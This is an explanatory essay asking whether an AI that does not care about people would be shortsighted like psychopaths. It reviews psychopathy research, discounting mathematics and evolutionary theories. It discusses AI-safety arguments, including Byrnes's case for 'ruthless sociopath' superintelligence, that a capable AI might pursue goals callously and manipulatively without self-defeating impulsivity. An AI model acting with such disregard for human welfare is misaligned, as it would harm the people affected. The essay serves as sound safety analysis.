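# Whether an AI that does not care about others would share the shortsightedness of psychopaths

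## The question and the ideas behind it

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits that includes callousness and manipulation, and often impulsive and antisocial conduct. Callousness means a lack of concern for what happens to others, whether or not the callous person understands their feelings. Estimates of how many people meet the clinical threshold range from under 1% to about 3% of the population, compared with 15 to 30% of prisoners. Many people with psychopathy act on impulse, drift without workable plans and end up back in prison, even though someone who lies well and feels no guilt might be expected to prosper at other people's expense. Their shortsightedness limits the harm they do.

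People who worry about advanced AI have often used the psychopath as an example of what could go wrong. Suppose developers build a very capable AI but fail to make it care about people, in the sense of valuing their welfare for its own sake. If callous people often ruin their own plans, would a callous AI do the same? If so, its own failings would partly contain it. The usual answer is no, because psychopathic impulsivity comes from human evolution, while how far ahead an AI looks depends on its training. That may well be right, but it combines several claims about people and machines, some of which have much better support than others.

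### Where the question came from

In 2012 the pseudonymous writer Gwern posted *Notes on Psychopathy* on the forum LessWrong. It is a long set of research excerpts that Gwern had compiled for the Singularity Institute, an early AI-safety organisation. Gwern wanted to know whether psychopaths could be dismissed as "broken" and so irrelevant to AI. If they were healthy human beings, able to gain wealth and power, and were still destructive after an ordinary upbringing, then a working mind would not necessarily care about others, and nobody could count on an AI to do so. If instead some general malfunction explained both their callousness and their failures, we could learn little from them about a machine that works.

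Gwern's excerpts include evidence for and against the idea that psychopaths are shortsighted. In one study of 299 offenders, 65% of those with psychopathy had a new conviction within three years, compared with 25% of the rest, which suggests that psychopaths cannot manage their own interests. But Harris and Rice reviewed attempts at treatment and concluded that psychopaths have nothing "wrong" with them that therapy could fix, and that they follow a viable evolved strategy of lying, cheating and manipulating. Most of the evidence also comes from prisoners and forensic patients. According to another excerpt, the cleverest psychopaths may be in business or politics, where researchers seldom test them.

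Gwern's question was mainly about care. Foresight came up more directly in 2025, in the comments on an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer using the name A. Nobody. The writer argued that morality is an evolutionary adaptation that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with human-level ability or better across most intellectual work) would have no reason to develop. A commenter asked why, in that case, psychopaths don't already control society. A. Nobody replied that there are too few of them, at about 2% of the population; they don't cooperate with one another merely because they are all psychopaths; they eventually die; and they are mostly disorganised, with emotions and desires that get in the way of pursuing goals efficiently. A. Nobody added that a superintelligent AGI "would not be affected by any of the above."

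Only the point about disorganisation concerns shortsightedness, and the reply gives no separate argument that an AGI would be free of it. The essay had simply described AGI throughout as an efficient optimiser, and whether that description is justified is a large part of the question.

### What the psychopathy checklist measures

Most clinical and forensic work measures psychopathy with the psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A rater interviews the person, reads the institutional file and scores each of 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present), so totals run from 0 to 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30, though some countries use 25. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, gives the standard grouping of the items into four facets and two broader factors.

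| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiosity; pathological lying; manipulativeness |
| Factor 1 | Affective | lack of remorse; shallow emotion; lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| Factor 2 | Lifestyle | proneness to boredom; impulsivity; irresponsibility; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals |
| Factor 2 | Antisocial | poor behavioural control; early conduct problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility |

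Two more items, promiscuous sexual behaviour and many short marital relationships, add to the total without belonging to either factor.

Impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals are both on the checklist. A finding that psychopaths are shortsighted is therefore partly true by construction, since raters gave those people points for it. Full marks on all eight Factor 1 items come to 16 points, and the two items that belong to neither factor can add 4, so an extremely callous and manipulative person who scores zero on Factor 2 can get at most 20. *Gray matter correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population*, a comparison of reviews of brain-imaging research, gives the customary bands, and 20 falls in the non-psychopathic one. To reach 30 with a zero on every Lifestyle item, a person would need the maximum on each of the other 15 items. A patient, law-abiding,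 wholly callous person is the closest human match for the AI in the question, but could not score high enough to be classified as a psychopath.

Some researchers think the checklist relies too heavily on crime. *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* describes a rival three-factor model that drops nearly all the criminality items, because its proponents see crime as a consequence of psychopathy rather than a core part of it. But that model still includes a factor for impulsive conduct, so it has the same problem of building shortsightedness into the measure of psychopathy.

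Who counts as a psychopath also depends a good deal on the cutoff score. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* reports that 15.2% of its sample counted as psychopathic at a threshold of 25 and 4.2% at 30. The average score on the Interpersonal facet was just under 1 out of a possible 8, so smooth manipulators were rare even among young violent offenders. Most researchers now treat psychopathy as a matter of degree. For a question about AI, it is safer to ask how callous traits relate to shortsighted ones across all people than to ask what "psychopaths" are like.

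### Four kinds of shortsightedness

Psychopathy researchers usually use Factor 2 as a proxy for impulsivity, but it is crude because it mixes temperament with events such as juvenile delinquency. The word "shortsighted" is no more precise in ordinary speech. It covers at least four things, and a person or machine can have one without the others.

Steep discounting means valuing a reward much less the later it comes. This is a preference, and someone can act on it deliberately. A person who thinks it over and takes 50 dollars today instead of 100 dollars next year discounts steeply but has made no mistake by their own standards.

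Acting impulsively means acting before weighing the consequences, so the same person might have chosen to wait after a minute's thought. The psychologist David Cox encountered such impulsiveness when he studied British bomb-disposal units in Northern Ireland, according to a book by Babiak and Hare cited in Gwern's notes. Cox expected psychopaths to excel at work that requires staying calm under fire, but the soldiers called them "cowboys" who were unreliable, impulsive and careless about detail. Most were weeded out during training, and those who passed didn't last long.

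Poor planning is a separate problem, because a person may care about next year and stop to think about it, yet still be unable to work out the steps that lead there. The evidence on planning in psychopathy is more favourable than the checklist suggests. Blair and colleagues, in a 2005 book that Gwern excerpts at length, report no impairment on classic tests of executive function, the mental skills people use to plan, switch between rules and hold back habitual responses. People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, unlike people with psychopathy, do badly on one of these tests, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. But laboratory tests like this last minutes, while a lack of realistic goals shows up over years, so normal scores don't rule out poor long-term planning.

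The remaining kind is failure to learn from punishment, which Joseph Newman and colleagues isolated with a card game. After each card, the player decides whether to keep playing. At first ten out of ten cards win, then nine, then eight, and so on down to none. It makes sense to stop when only four in ten win. Adults with psychopathy, and children with similar traits, tend to play on through repeated losses and may lose everything they had gained.

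Newman and Kosson found this weakness only when a task offered rewards as well as punishments. Psychopathic participants made more errors than others on that task, but did about as well when it involved punishment alone. Gwern, commenting on this literature, asked whether such behaviour is irrational or whether psychopaths just value rewards more and fear injury less. We can't tell which from the card game alone, though someone who keeps playing until the points are gone does seem to be making a mistake, even if points are what they want.

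Distinguishing these matters for machines because an artificial agent could easily have some of them without the others. A chess program searches many moves ahead and learns from its losses, but it has no goals beyond the end of the game.

### Two formulas for discounting

Of the four, discounting is the one with a standard mathematics, and both psychologists and AI researchers use it. Economists and AI researchers usually start from the exponential form:

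V = γ^t R

Here R is the size of a reward, t is the delay before it arrives, V is its value now, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 per day, 100 dollars due in ten days is worth about 35 dollars today, and 100 dollars due in twenty days is worth about 12. Each extra day cuts the value by a tenth. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward, and γ is the discount factor in the training objective.

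People and other animals tend to follow a different curve, the hyperbolic form:

V = R / (1 + kt)

The higher a person's k, the faster delayed rewards lose value for them. If k is 0.1 per day, 100 dollars in ten days is worth 50 dollars today, and 100 dollars in twenty days is worth about 33. The value drops quickly at first and then more slowly.

Because of this difference in shape, a hyperbolic discounter's preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a stranger's offer. Many people would take a million dollars now over 1.1 million tomorrow, but many of the same people would wait the extra day if the choice were between a million in 365 days and 1.1 million in 366. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 does the same. It values tomorrow's 1.1 million at about 917,000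 dollars now, less than the million in hand. From a year away, it values the larger sum at about 14,800 dollars and the smaller at about 13,500. An exponential discounter never switches, because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. A hyperbolic discounter can therefore form a patient plan and abandon it when the reward is close, which from outside looks a lot like impulsive action.

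Fedus and colleagues also recount a result from a 1998 paper by Sozou, which suggests that steep discounting can be a reasonable response to a dangerous world. Suppose an agent might die before it collects a reward, and the risk is constant at a known rate λ. Its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which is the exponential formula with γ = e^(−λ). A γ of 0.9 per day therefore suits an agent with a one-in-ten chance of dying each day. Now suppose the agent doesn't know the rate, and its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the survival chances over those beliefs gives 1 / (1 + kt), the hyperbolic formula. (Roughly, an agent that has lasted a long time has evidence that its surroundings are fairly safe.) The result also connects two items on A. Nobody's list, since an agent that expected to survive indefinitely would have less reason to take what it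 can today.

### The argument in steps

Neither Gwern nor A. Nobody wrote out the reasoning by which one gets from psychopaths to a farsighted, uncaring AI. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Callousness and shortsightedness are separable in people.
2. Human shortsightedness has a cause of its own: an evolved niche in which quick gains paid off.
3. Training sets how far ahead an AI looks.
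4. So a lack of care in an AI does not predict shortsightedness.

Separability matters mostly because even a few people who are both callous and patient would show that lacking care does not make foresight impossible. Gwern's notes give a small example, in which Ishikawa and colleagues compared 13 psychopaths from the community who had avoided conviction with 16 who had been convicted. The two groups admitted to similar amounts of crime, but the unconvicted group did better on tests of executive function. The premise about evolution is then needed to explain why callousness and shortsightedness still so often occur together, and why that reason would not apply to a machine.

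There are objections to each step of the argument. Callous and impulsive traits may not be separable, since they are moderately correlated and most of the patient callous people in the literature come from very small samples. The evolutionary premise conflicts with some psychologists' view that the same missing emotion makes a person both callous and unable to learn from loss, so the shortsightedness has no separate cause. The claim about training is open to doubt because an agent's goals may reach further, or less far, than the objective that shaped it. The conclusion may not hold for today's language models because they learn from human writing, where callousness and recklessness often appear together.

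A commenter on the 2025 essay also raised the objection about training, pointing out that machine learning finds its models through billions of tiny, partly random updates and so resembles natural selection more than design. A. Nobody replied that human designers at least choose what the process selects for, whereas no one chose what evolution selected for. Both are partly right, because designers choose the objective but not everything about the agent that training produces.

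Even if all three premises hold, they show only that an uncaring AI is as likely to be shortsighted as a caring one, and both probabilities could be high. An AI whose training rewarded only immediate results might be as shortsighted as any card player in Newman's game, for reasons unrelated to callousness. Nobody claimed the stronger conclusion that a superintelligent AI would lack the psychopath's failings.

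The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a reason for the stronger claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), which concerns artificial superintelligence. Byrnes starts from an AI that can do impressive things, such as founding and running innovative companies for years without help, and asks how it finds the actions that work. One possibility is that it has desires about the future and searches for ways to fulfil them. Byrnes argues that such an agent will be ruthless unless its designers find some way to prevent it, and nobody yet knows how. Byrnes assumes foresight from the start, because an AI that could not plan could not run the company. Psychologists have mostly studied callous people who failed badly enough to end up in prison, while Byrnes considers only uncaring machines that succeed, so it is hardly surprising that the two groups look so different in foresight.

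The other possibility Byrnes allows is that an AI can do impressive things by imitation, learning to predict what a skilled human would do and then doing it. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way, though a commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training. On this account, imitators are not ruthless by default, because most of the people they imitate are not. But that reasoning also weakens the step from premises to conclusion, because a model that picked up callousness by imitating callous people could also pick up their recklessness.

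## How closely callousness and shortsightedness go together in people

The argument's first premise is that callousness and shortsightedness are separable in people. The two clearly overlap on the standard checklist. In samples of prisoners, the correlation between Factor 1 (the interpersonal and emotional traits) and Factor 2 (the impulsive and antisocial ones) is usually about 0.5, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is strong for personality research, but it allows many exceptions. If both scores followed bell curves, about one in six people in the top tenth on Factor 1 would be below average on Factor 2.

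The correlation is only a starting point, because each factor combines different traits. It is more informative to measure discounting, impulsive action and planning separately and see which psychopathic traits go with each. The results differ quite a lot among these three kinds of shortsightedness.

### Discounting and the four facets

The most detailed comparison is *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy* (West, Psederska and colleagues, 2023), which analysed data on 479 adults in Bulgaria. Just over half were former drug users and the rest were non-users. Interviewers rated everyone on a 12-item version of the psychopathy checklist, with three items for each facet, and 45 people scored above its cutoff for psychopathy.

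Participants also completed eight measures of impulsivity. To measure discounting, the researchers asked 27 questions that each offered a smaller sum now or a larger one after a delay of between a week and six months, and estimated k from the answers. A second task measured impulsive action by counting how often people responded to a five-digit number when they should have held back. A third measured how sensibly they bet. The other five measures were questionnaires, two of which measured the tendency to act rashly in a bad mood (negative urgency) or a good one (positive urgency).

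West and colleagues then estimated how well the eight measures predicted each facet. In the table, a coefficient of 0.15 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on a measure, but the same on the other seven, score on average 0.15 standard deviations higher on the facet.

| Measure | Interpersonal | Affective | Lifestyle | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
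| Impulsive action | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Quality of bets | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| General impulsivity | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Lack of premeditation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Negative urgency | −0.11 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Positive urgency | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Sensation seeking | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Variation explained by all eight | 16% | 19% | 33% | 23% |

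Discounting was associated with all four facets, and the largest coefficient was for the Interpersonal facet, which covers charm, grandiosity and deceit. If callous and manipulative people were as patient as anyone else, we would expect discounting to be associated with the Lifestyle facet but not with the Interpersonal or Affective ones. A further analysis, which compared the measures across every possible combination of predictors, ranked discounting third in importance for the Interpersonal facet and lower for the Affective and Antisocial ones. These results fit poorly with the popular image of the smooth manipulator who patiently plans far ahead.

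The ranking is uncertain, though. The gap between 0.15 and 0.11 is well within the margin of error, and the three Interpersonal items agreed poorly with one another (a reliability of 0.55, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). On average, discounting accounted for only about 1 or 2% of the variation in any facet. The models also did not hold the other facets constant. Manipulative people tend to have higher Lifestyle scores too, so the Lifestyle facet may explain some of the link between manipulation and discounting.

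Positive urgency, the tendency to lose control of oneself when feeling good, is a bigger problem for the premise. People who scored high on the Affective facet, the closest of the four to callousness, were noticeably more likely to report it. But general impulsivity, measured by a questionnaire about everyday carelessness and restlessness, correlated with the Lifestyle facet and hardly at all with the Affective facet or the other two.

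Earlier research had mostly found a clearer difference between the two factors. Psederska, Thomson and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Psychopathy on Neurocognitive Domains of Impulsivity*, summarise studies that linked Factor 1 (interpersonal and emotional traits) to lower impulsivity and Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial traits) to higher impulsivity. They also tested 693 people from the same Bulgarian project, including 183 with a history of heroin dependence and 191 with a history of amphetamine dependence. In the heroin group, people who scored higher on Factor 1 took fewer risks in a betting task and did better at a go/no-go task, in which the player gets used to responding and must occasionally hold back. Factor 2 traits predicted worse self-restraint in both the heroin and amphetamine groups.

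The results for amphetamine users fit that pattern less well. Those with few of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy did worse on a gambling task but were better at stopping an action they had already begun. Because the apparent benefit of these traits changes with the drug and the task, it is hard to be confident that they bring self-control. Psederska and colleagues also mention an earlier study of heroin users that found no relationship between psychopathy and discounting.

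Part of the disagreement may be statistical. Researchers who report that Factor 1 goes with low impulsivity have often first removed its overlap with Factor 2, which amounts to comparing callous people with others who are equally antisocial. West and colleagues did not make this adjustment. It isn't obvious which comparison is right, because Factor 2 partly measures impulsivity, so holding it constant removes some of what the comparison is supposed to detect.

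### Planning and impulsive action

Laboratory tests of planning separate the traits more clearly. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) combined 50 studies with 5,694 participants. It included only "cold" tests, which have no rewards, punishments or emotional content, so it left out tasks like Newman's card game. The planning tests were mostly mazes and puzzles that require thinking several moves ahead. The table shows the results in standard deviations, with negative numbers for worse performance.

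| Traits | Planning | Holding back a response |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal and affective traits, all measures | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Lifestyle and antisocial traits, all measures | −0.44 | −0.23 |
| Factor 1, checklist-type measures only | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| Factor 2, checklist-type measures only | −0.52 | −0.23 |
| Boldness | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Meanness | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Disinhibition | −0.46 | −0.29 |

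The top two rows support the premise, since most of the planning deficit is associated with lifestyle and antisocial traits. But the contrast is much smaller on checklist-type measures, where Factor 1 has a planning deficit of 0.39. The difference between measures is probably due to boldness. Some questionnaires count fearlessness and social confidence as psychopathic traits and group them with the interpersonal traits. Bold people do as well as others on planning tests, or slightly better, so including boldness makes the whole group look more capable.

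Meanness is the trait closest to callousness, so its row matters more here than either average. The deficits in that row are close to zero. However, only five studies contributed to the planning figures for boldness, meanness and disinhibition, and the uncertainty range for meanness runs from a moderate deficit (−0.42) to a small advantage (0.20). Burghart and colleagues also found signs that small studies with striking results had inflated the overall planning effect, so the real effect is probably smaller than the reported half a standard deviation.

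*Psychopathy and response inhibition* (Gillespie, Lee and colleagues, 2022) covers only impulsive action, measured with go/no-go tasks and tasks in which people must cancel a movement on a signal. Across 17 studies and 1,394 people, the correlation between psychopathy and performance was −0.14. That accounts for about 2% of the differences between people, so a psychopathy score is a very weak predictor of how well a particular person can stop themselves pressing a button. The correlation did not differ significantly between interpersonal or affective traits and lifestyle or antisocial ones. Burghart and colleagues, using more results, did find a difference, so the split is less certain for impulsive action than for planning.

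### Discounting other people

None of these tests measures care itself. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (Nero, Dressel and colleagues, 2025) came much closer by measuring social discounting, which means valuing a benefit to another person less the more socially distant that person is. Participants imagined a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them to a stranger, and named real people for seven positions on it. For each of the seven, they made nine hypothetical choices between keeping a sum for themselves, from 75 to 155 dollars, and splitting 150 dollars equally with that person. The sum at which they switched from keeping to sharing showed how much they would give up for that person.

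The researchers fitted a curve to each participant's answers:

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

This is the hyperbolic formula for delay, with social distance N in place of time. V₀ is the undiscounted value and v is the amount the participant would give up. If V₀ is $80 and k is 0.05, the participant would give up $40 for the twentieth person on the list and about $13 for the hundredth, a stranger. A higher k means generosity falls faster with social distance.

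Nero and colleagues compared 288 adults with very high psychopathy scores with 427 controls from the general population. The high group had scored in the top 5% for their gender on the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, a questionnaire with separate scales for boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Most of them had found the study through a non-profit's website about psychopathy. The high group discounted other people much more steeply than controls did, by 0.91 standard deviations, so its average member was more selfish on this measure than roughly 82% of controls. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, gender, income and intelligence.

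When Nero and colleagues entered the three scales together, only meanness predicted social discounting. Burghart and colleagues had found that poor planning scores went with disinhibition and hardly at all with meanness. Indifference to others and weak planning therefore have different correlates even within the same family of questionnaires, which is some of the best evidence for the premise. The two results come from different people, though, and finding both in one sample would be much more convincing.

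Nero and colleagues did not measure discounting over time, so we can't tell from their data whether the people who gave least weight to others also gave little weight to their own future. Some of the participants' reports about their lives suggest recklessness. In the high-psychopathy group, 61% said they had driven under the influence, compared with 19% of controls, and 59% admitted reckless driving, compared with 16% of controls. But these people had qualified for the study with a total score that included disinhibition, so one would expect the group to be high in both meanness and recklessness. The researchers also interviewed 44 of them with a version of the checklist, and the average score was 14.3, below the clinical cutoff of 18.

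The same study provides rough evidence that lower intelligence explains little of why callous people plan badly. On a 13-question reasoning test, the high-psychopathy group averaged 5.2 correct answers and the controls 5.6, a difference of only 0.20 standard deviations. Among all participants, the more intelligent ones were slightly more selfish towards distant people, once the analysis controlled for psychopathy and the other variables.

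### Callous people with self-control

If callousness and shortsightedness are separable, there should be people who care little about others but manage their own lives competently. The two main candidates in psychology are people with Machiavellian personalities and "successful" psychopaths.

Machiavellianism is a personality trait marked by cynicism and a willingness to manipulate others for gain. Researchers often study it with narcissism and psychopathy, and call the three the Dark Triad. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a 2026 review of research on prisoners, links Machiavellianism mainly to deception and to crime committed for a purpose, and psychopathy to impulsive and violent crime. These findings fit the idea that a person can be uncaring and still scheme patiently.

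But when researchers ask people directly about the future, Machiavellians don't look especially patient. *The Dark Triad Traits from a Life History Perspective in Six Countries* includes a survey of 1,032 people who completed a questionnaire on how much they consider the later consequences of what they do. Machiavellianism had a correlation of −0.13 with the result, so the more Machiavellian respondents were slightly less concerned with the future. Among men the correlation was almost exactly zero. (The same survey also bears on whether these traits belong to an evolved strategy of living fast.)

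The idea that Machiavellians are master planners may therefore come more from the name than from the data. But the premise requires only that people can be manipulative and uncaring while being about as farsighted as everyone else, and a correlation of −0.13 is compatible with many such people.

"Successful" psychopaths, a looser category, are people with strong psychopathic traits who have stayed out of crime, or at least have never been caught. One explanation, the compensatory model, is that some psychopathic people develop unusually strong self-control, which restrains their antisocial impulses. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* reports some support from brain scans. People with more primary psychopathy, which roughly corresponds to Factor 1, had denser grey matter in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in impulse control.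 Secondary psychopathy, which is closer to Factor 2, showed no such pattern. This evidence is indirect at best, because grey matter density doesn't measure how patiently people behave.

Emily Lasko and David Chester tested the model with data on 1,354 adolescents whom courts had found guilty of offences and who had answered questions about themselves repeatedly over seven years. Those with higher psychopathy scores at the start improved faster in general impulse control and in their ability to hold back aggression. The "successful" ones, meaning those who reoffended less, improved fastest. So a person can have marked psychopathic traits at one age and considerably better self-control a few years later.

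PsyPost's *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates successful from unsuccessful psychopaths* (2021) reports that the successful group gained impulse control faster than their more prosocial peers but still ended up with less of it. People who start low also have more room to improve, and some would probably score better at the next measurement just by chance. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers expected their findings to apply to various forms of success, but "successful" is a generous label because every participant had already been in trouble with the law. The study is good evidence that callous people's impulsivity can change, but rather weak evidence that it ever falls to an ordinary level.

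*Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* describes a group of adolescents who had persistently high callous and unemotional traits without the rule-breaking and aggression of conduct disorder. They scored low on anxiety and on reactive aggression, the hot-tempered kind people show when provoked. The researchers suggested that better emotional and behavioural control might be protecting them, and that they might be on the way to becoming successful psychopaths. These adolescents were not recruited from a prison, and they resemble the person the premise describes more than most of the adults in this literature do.

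### What prison samples leave out

Impulsive offenders are easier to catch, so studies of prisoners will tend to miss people who are both callous and careful. That would make callous people look more shortsighted than they are. Selection can also produce the opposite error, though this is less obvious.

If a tenth of a population of 10,000 is callous and a tenth is impulsive, with no connection between the traits, then 100 people have both, 900 are only callous and 900 are only impulsive. If half of those with both traits are in prison, along with a tenth of those with only one and one in 200 of those with neither, the inmates will include 50 people with both traits, 90 who are only callous, 90 who are only impulsive and about 40 with neither. Of the callous inmates, 36% are impulsive. That is higher than the 10% among all callous people in the population, but much lower than the 69% among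 the other inmates.

In this example, a researcher who compared callous prisoners with the general public would wrongly conclude that callousness and impulsivity go together, while one who compared them with other prisoners would wrongly conclude that callousness protects against impulsivity. Real prisons won't match these numbers, but something similar could explain some of the reports that Factor 1 goes with good self-control among offenders. The correlation of about 0.5 between the factors in prison samples could also overstate or understate the correlation in the general population, depending on how the two traits together affect someone's chance of being imprisoned.

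The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a study samples offenders or the general community. Gillespie and colleagues found almost the same correlation between psychopathy and poor response inhibition in criminal samples (−0.137) as in non-criminal ones (−0.135), although the criminal figure was very imprecise. Burghart and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between offender and community samples. But *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning* reports that a forensic group had more disinhibition than a non-forensic group, which had more boldness. People inside and outside institutions may therefore be psychopathic in different ways, even if the link between a given trait and response inhibition is similar in both groups.

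Recruiting from the community doesn't remove the problem. Nero and colleagues point out that studies of successful psychopaths have usually been small, and that living in an institution may affect test performance. Their own sample avoids both difficulties, but it consists largely of people who had looked for information about psychopathy and then volunteered for research. A callous person who is doing well and has something to hide has little reason to look for that information or to volunteer.

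### Larsen's challenge

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks the whole picture of the psychopath is mistaken. *Psychopathy Unmasked* (Larsen, 2025) argues that people with the diagnosis are hardly more violent than other offenders and do not "reliably lack empathy or impulse control." *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes Larsen as writing that in empathy experiments such people are "entirely indistinguishable from normal controls."

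The main support comes from *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?* (2025), a review by Larsen and three colleagues. It covers 66 studies and 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklists. Of 1,672 results, only 182, or about 11%, were statistically significant. If lack of empathy were central to psychopathy, one would expect a larger share of the results to be significant.

Counting significant results is a poor way to decide whether an effect exists, however, because small studies usually miss small effects. Gillespie and colleagues calculated that the typical study in their review had only about a 20% chance of detecting the effect they found in the combined data. A study would have needed about 300 participants to have an 80% chance, and most had fewer than 100. Their figures are for response inhibition, but if empathy research has similar problems, a weak effect would produce significant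 results about 11% of the time, while no effect would produce them nearer 5% of the time.

Meta-analyses, which pool the sizes of effects and so can detect weaker ones, do find differences. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022) reports that the more harmful interpersonal traits correlated at −0.16 with understanding others' feelings and −0.25 with sharing them. Boldness was unrelated to understanding others' feelings. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* combines 42 studies with 7,463 people in total and finds that those with more psychopathic traits are worse at working out what others think and feel. The result did not depend on whether researchers had used a clinical checklist or a questionnaire, so questionnaires probably don't explain why it differs from Larsen's review, which covered only checklist studies.

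The psychologist Ava Green gives a different reply in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*. Many empathy tests involve naming the emotion on a photographed face or responding to an imaginary situation. Someone could do this well and still feel no concern, or could switch empathy off whenever it got in the way. Green also argues that psychopathic traits vary by degree, so sharp differences between groups are unlikely, and that prisons contain more people high in Factor 2, while Factor 1 traits may appear outside prison without severe antisocial behaviour. These points are reasonable, but if the tests are too crude for a failure to find differences to count against psychopathy, the differences they do find can't count for much either.

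The question about AI requires distinguishing between recognising distress and caring about it. Most of the tests in Larsen's review measure understanding, and a person who is completely indifferent to others could still get an average score on them. Nero and colleagues measured something closer to concern and found a difference of nearly a standard deviation, far larger than the typical result in empathy research.

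Larsen has a stronger case on impulse control. The average deficit is not zero, but a correlation of −0.14 hardly justifies treating weak self-restraint as a defining feature of psychopathy. If callous people mostly have normal impulse control, the premise is easier to defend, because callousness and impulsiveness are only weakly linked. But then it is harder to explain why so many people with high checklist scores are back in court within three years. As with planning, short laboratory tasks may miss problems that appear in real life, or the frequent returns to court may mostly reflect the criminal history that the checklist itself counts.

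### How separable the traits are

The evidence is enough to support the weakest form of the premise, that a person can lack concern for others without being especially shortsighted. The clearest support comes from planning deficits, which are associated mainly with disinhibition and barely at all with meanness. Callous people are also close to normal in their ability to hold back a response.

The evidence doesn't show that callousness and shortsightedness are independent. The factors correlate substantially, people high on the Affective facet report acting rashly in good moods, and discounting has a weak link with every facet in the one study that examined all four together. The case for independence is also thinnest for discounting over time, the form of shortsightedness with the closest counterpart in the design of learning machines. None of these studies measured both concern for others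 and discounting over time in a large sample of callous people outside prison, so nobody knows how common patient callous people are. Even if some callous people are not shortsighted, the remaining overlap may come from a cause that produces both traits. In that case, an uncaring AI could still be shortsighted, depending on what the cause was and whether an AI could have it.

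## The explanation from evolution

The argument's second premise is that human shortsightedness has a separate cause from callousness, an evolved niche that favored quick gains. If so, the two traits overlap in humans because of the conditions in which human ancestors lived, and an uncaring machine with a different history might not be shortsighted. Two theories describe such a niche. One treats psychopathy as a form of cheating that works while few people do it, and the other treats it as a way of life suited to danger. Researchers often combine the two theories, although the theories rest on different assumptions and face different objections.

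### How cheating can persist while it is rare

The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed an influential version of the cheating theory in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995). (Her "sociopaths" are roughly the people most researchers call psychopaths.) The theory starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But when people meet repeatedly and can choose their partners, nobody wants to play with a known defector. To profit from lasting partnerships, people need a reputation for cooperating, and most can get one only by cooperating.

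Mealey drew on Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, who had proposed that social emotions evolved to hold people to this policy. Guilt makes defecting unpleasant and affection makes cooperating rewarding, so people pass up gains that would lead to larger losses later. Other people can also see these emotions, which helps them judge whom to trust.

Once most people rely on such signs, someone who can fake them will benefit, but only while few others do the same. Suppose an honest person earns 3 points per meeting, and a cheat earns 5 from a trusting partner and nothing from a wary one. If 20% of people are wary, cheats average 4 points and do better than honest people. As cheats become more common, people grow more suspicious. When 60% are wary, cheats average only 2 points and their numbers fall. The population settles where 40% are wary, and honest people and cheats both average 3 points.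 Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a trait's success depends on how common it is. It can keep two types in a population, as in bluegill sunfish, where large males put their energy into growth and parenting while small "sneaker" males mate quickly and leave.

Mealey thought human cheats come in two kinds. Primary sociopaths have an extreme inherited temperament, lack the social emotions, and should appear at a low and steady rate in every society. Secondary sociopaths have more normal emotions but turn to cheating when they are losing in social competition, so their numbers should vary with social conditions.

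None of this yet explains why a callous cheat should also be shortsighted. The repeated game suggests one reason. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. Cooperating forever earns 3 points a round, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of γ per round, the two policies are worth:

Cooperate: 3 / (1 − γ)

Defect: 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

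Cooperating is worth more than cheating whenever γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 30 points and cheating is worth 14. A completely selfish player with that much patience would cooperate out of self-interest and might be hard to tell from a kind one. To live by cheating, a person has to care little about later rounds or be able to move on before others hear about it.

Mealey proposed a more physical reason, that primary sociopaths have an under-aroused nervous system, which makes them seek stimulation and respond weakly to punishment. On this theory, they can weigh gains and losses accurately, but delayed consequences have little influence on them. Mealey therefore recommended that society make punishment swift and predictable.

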